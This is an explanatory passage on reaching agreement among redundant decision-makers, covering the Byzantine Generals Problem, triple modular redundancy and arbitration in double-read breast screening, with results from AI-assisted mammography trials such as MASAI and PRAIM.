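All these designs need something to make the final choice. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a proposal by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that gives this task to a separate decision system, alongside the primary, monitoring and fallback systems. If the decision system fails, the others can't compensate. The designer can replace it with several computers that each decide independently, but they must then reach the same decision.

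Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). One party, the commander, sends an order to the others, and some of the parties may be faulty. A faulty party can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. All the working parties must settle on the same order, and if the commander is working, that order must be the one the commander sent.

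Three parties can't guarantee this if one may be faulty. Suppose the commander tells A to brake, and B tells A that the commander's order was to continue. A can't tell whether the commander sent different orders or B is misreporting. Because B may be the faulty one, A must follow the commander and brake. By the same reasoning, B must continue if the commander tells it to, even if A reports an order to brake. A faulty commander can therefore make A brake and B continue by sending them different orders.

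A fourth party solves the problem. The commander sends an order to A, B and C, who tell one another what they received, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If C is faulty, A and B each have two correct reports. If the commander is faulty, A, B and C work correctly, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

Agreement despite f faulty parties generally requires at least 3f + 1 parties. Fewer are enough if the parties use unforgeable signatures on their messages, because A would then notice if B misreported the commander's order.

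A trusted central voter needs only 2f + 1 modules to outvote f faulty ones, provided that the working modules all give the same answer. The three modules in triple modular redundancy (TMR) are therefore enough to outvote one faulty module. The voter makes one decision, so there are no separate decisions to reconcile. However, agreement between modules does not guarantee that their answer is correct.

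### Two readers for each mammogram

Many European breast screening programmes have two radiologists examine every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. If they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, a third reader or a panel decides. Some programmes also send cases to a panel when both readers find the mammogram suspicious.

Programmes don't recall everyone whom either reader flags, because they would recall too many healthy women. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and each reader independently flags 80% of the women with cancer and 4% of the others. Recalling every woman whom at least one reader flags would find about 58 cancers but also recall about 780 healthy women. If an arbiter instead decides the disputed cases, and recalls 70% of the disputed women who have cancer and 20% of those who don't, the programme finds about 52 cancers and recalls about 170 healthy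 women. Arbitration therefore prevents about 610 unnecessary recalls but misses about six cancers that one reader flagged.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023, tested AI as an additional reader. Two radiologists and an AI system examined the mammograms of 55,581 women, and a panel discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. Of the 269 cancers diagnosed as a result, the two radiologists had flagged 250, and one radiologist and the AI had flagged 261. Replacing the second radiologist with AI would therefore have added more diagnoses than it lost, if the panel had made the same decisions.

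More recent studies have given AI other roles. In the Swedish trial MASAI, the AI acted partly as a gate. It estimated each woman's risk, and the highest-risk mammograms went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists could also see the AI's assessment. In the German study PRAIM, radiologists could choose to use software that marked some mammograms as normal and warned them if they were about to dismiss a highly suspicious one. The table shows the results published in 2025 in *The Lancet Digital Health* (MASAI) and *Nature Medicine* (PRAIM).

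| Per 1,000 women | MASAI with AI | MASAI without | PRAIM with AI | PRAIM without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 20.9 | 19.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |

In MASAI, AI-supported screening found 338 cancers, compared with 262 for screening without AI, and reduced readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248. The trial assigned about 106,000 women at random to the two methods, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the result. PRAIM was larger, with about 463,000 women, but it was not randomised. Radiologists decided when to use the software, which could have affected the comparison even after adjustment for known differences.

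Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. MASAI therefore also counted the cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. The results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, showed 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. This is good evidence that the large reduction in workload did not lead to many more missed cancers, but the lower count in the AI group could be due to chance.

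It is harder to find out how often arbitration overturns a correct finding. A woman the panel clears usually has no further tests, so if she has cancer, it doesn't appear in the detection figures. In PRAIM, the software warned radiologists about nearly 4,000 mammograms that they had judged normal. The radiologists accepted about 1,100 of the warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The figures do not show how many of the rejected warnings were also right.

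A tumour that appears a year after screening may be new, or every reader may have missed it, so later cancers alone don't show whether the arbitration panel made a mistake. To identify the panel's mistakes, a programme has to record each reader's original finding and its location, follow the women whose findings the panel dismissed, and check whether a later cancer appears in the same place.
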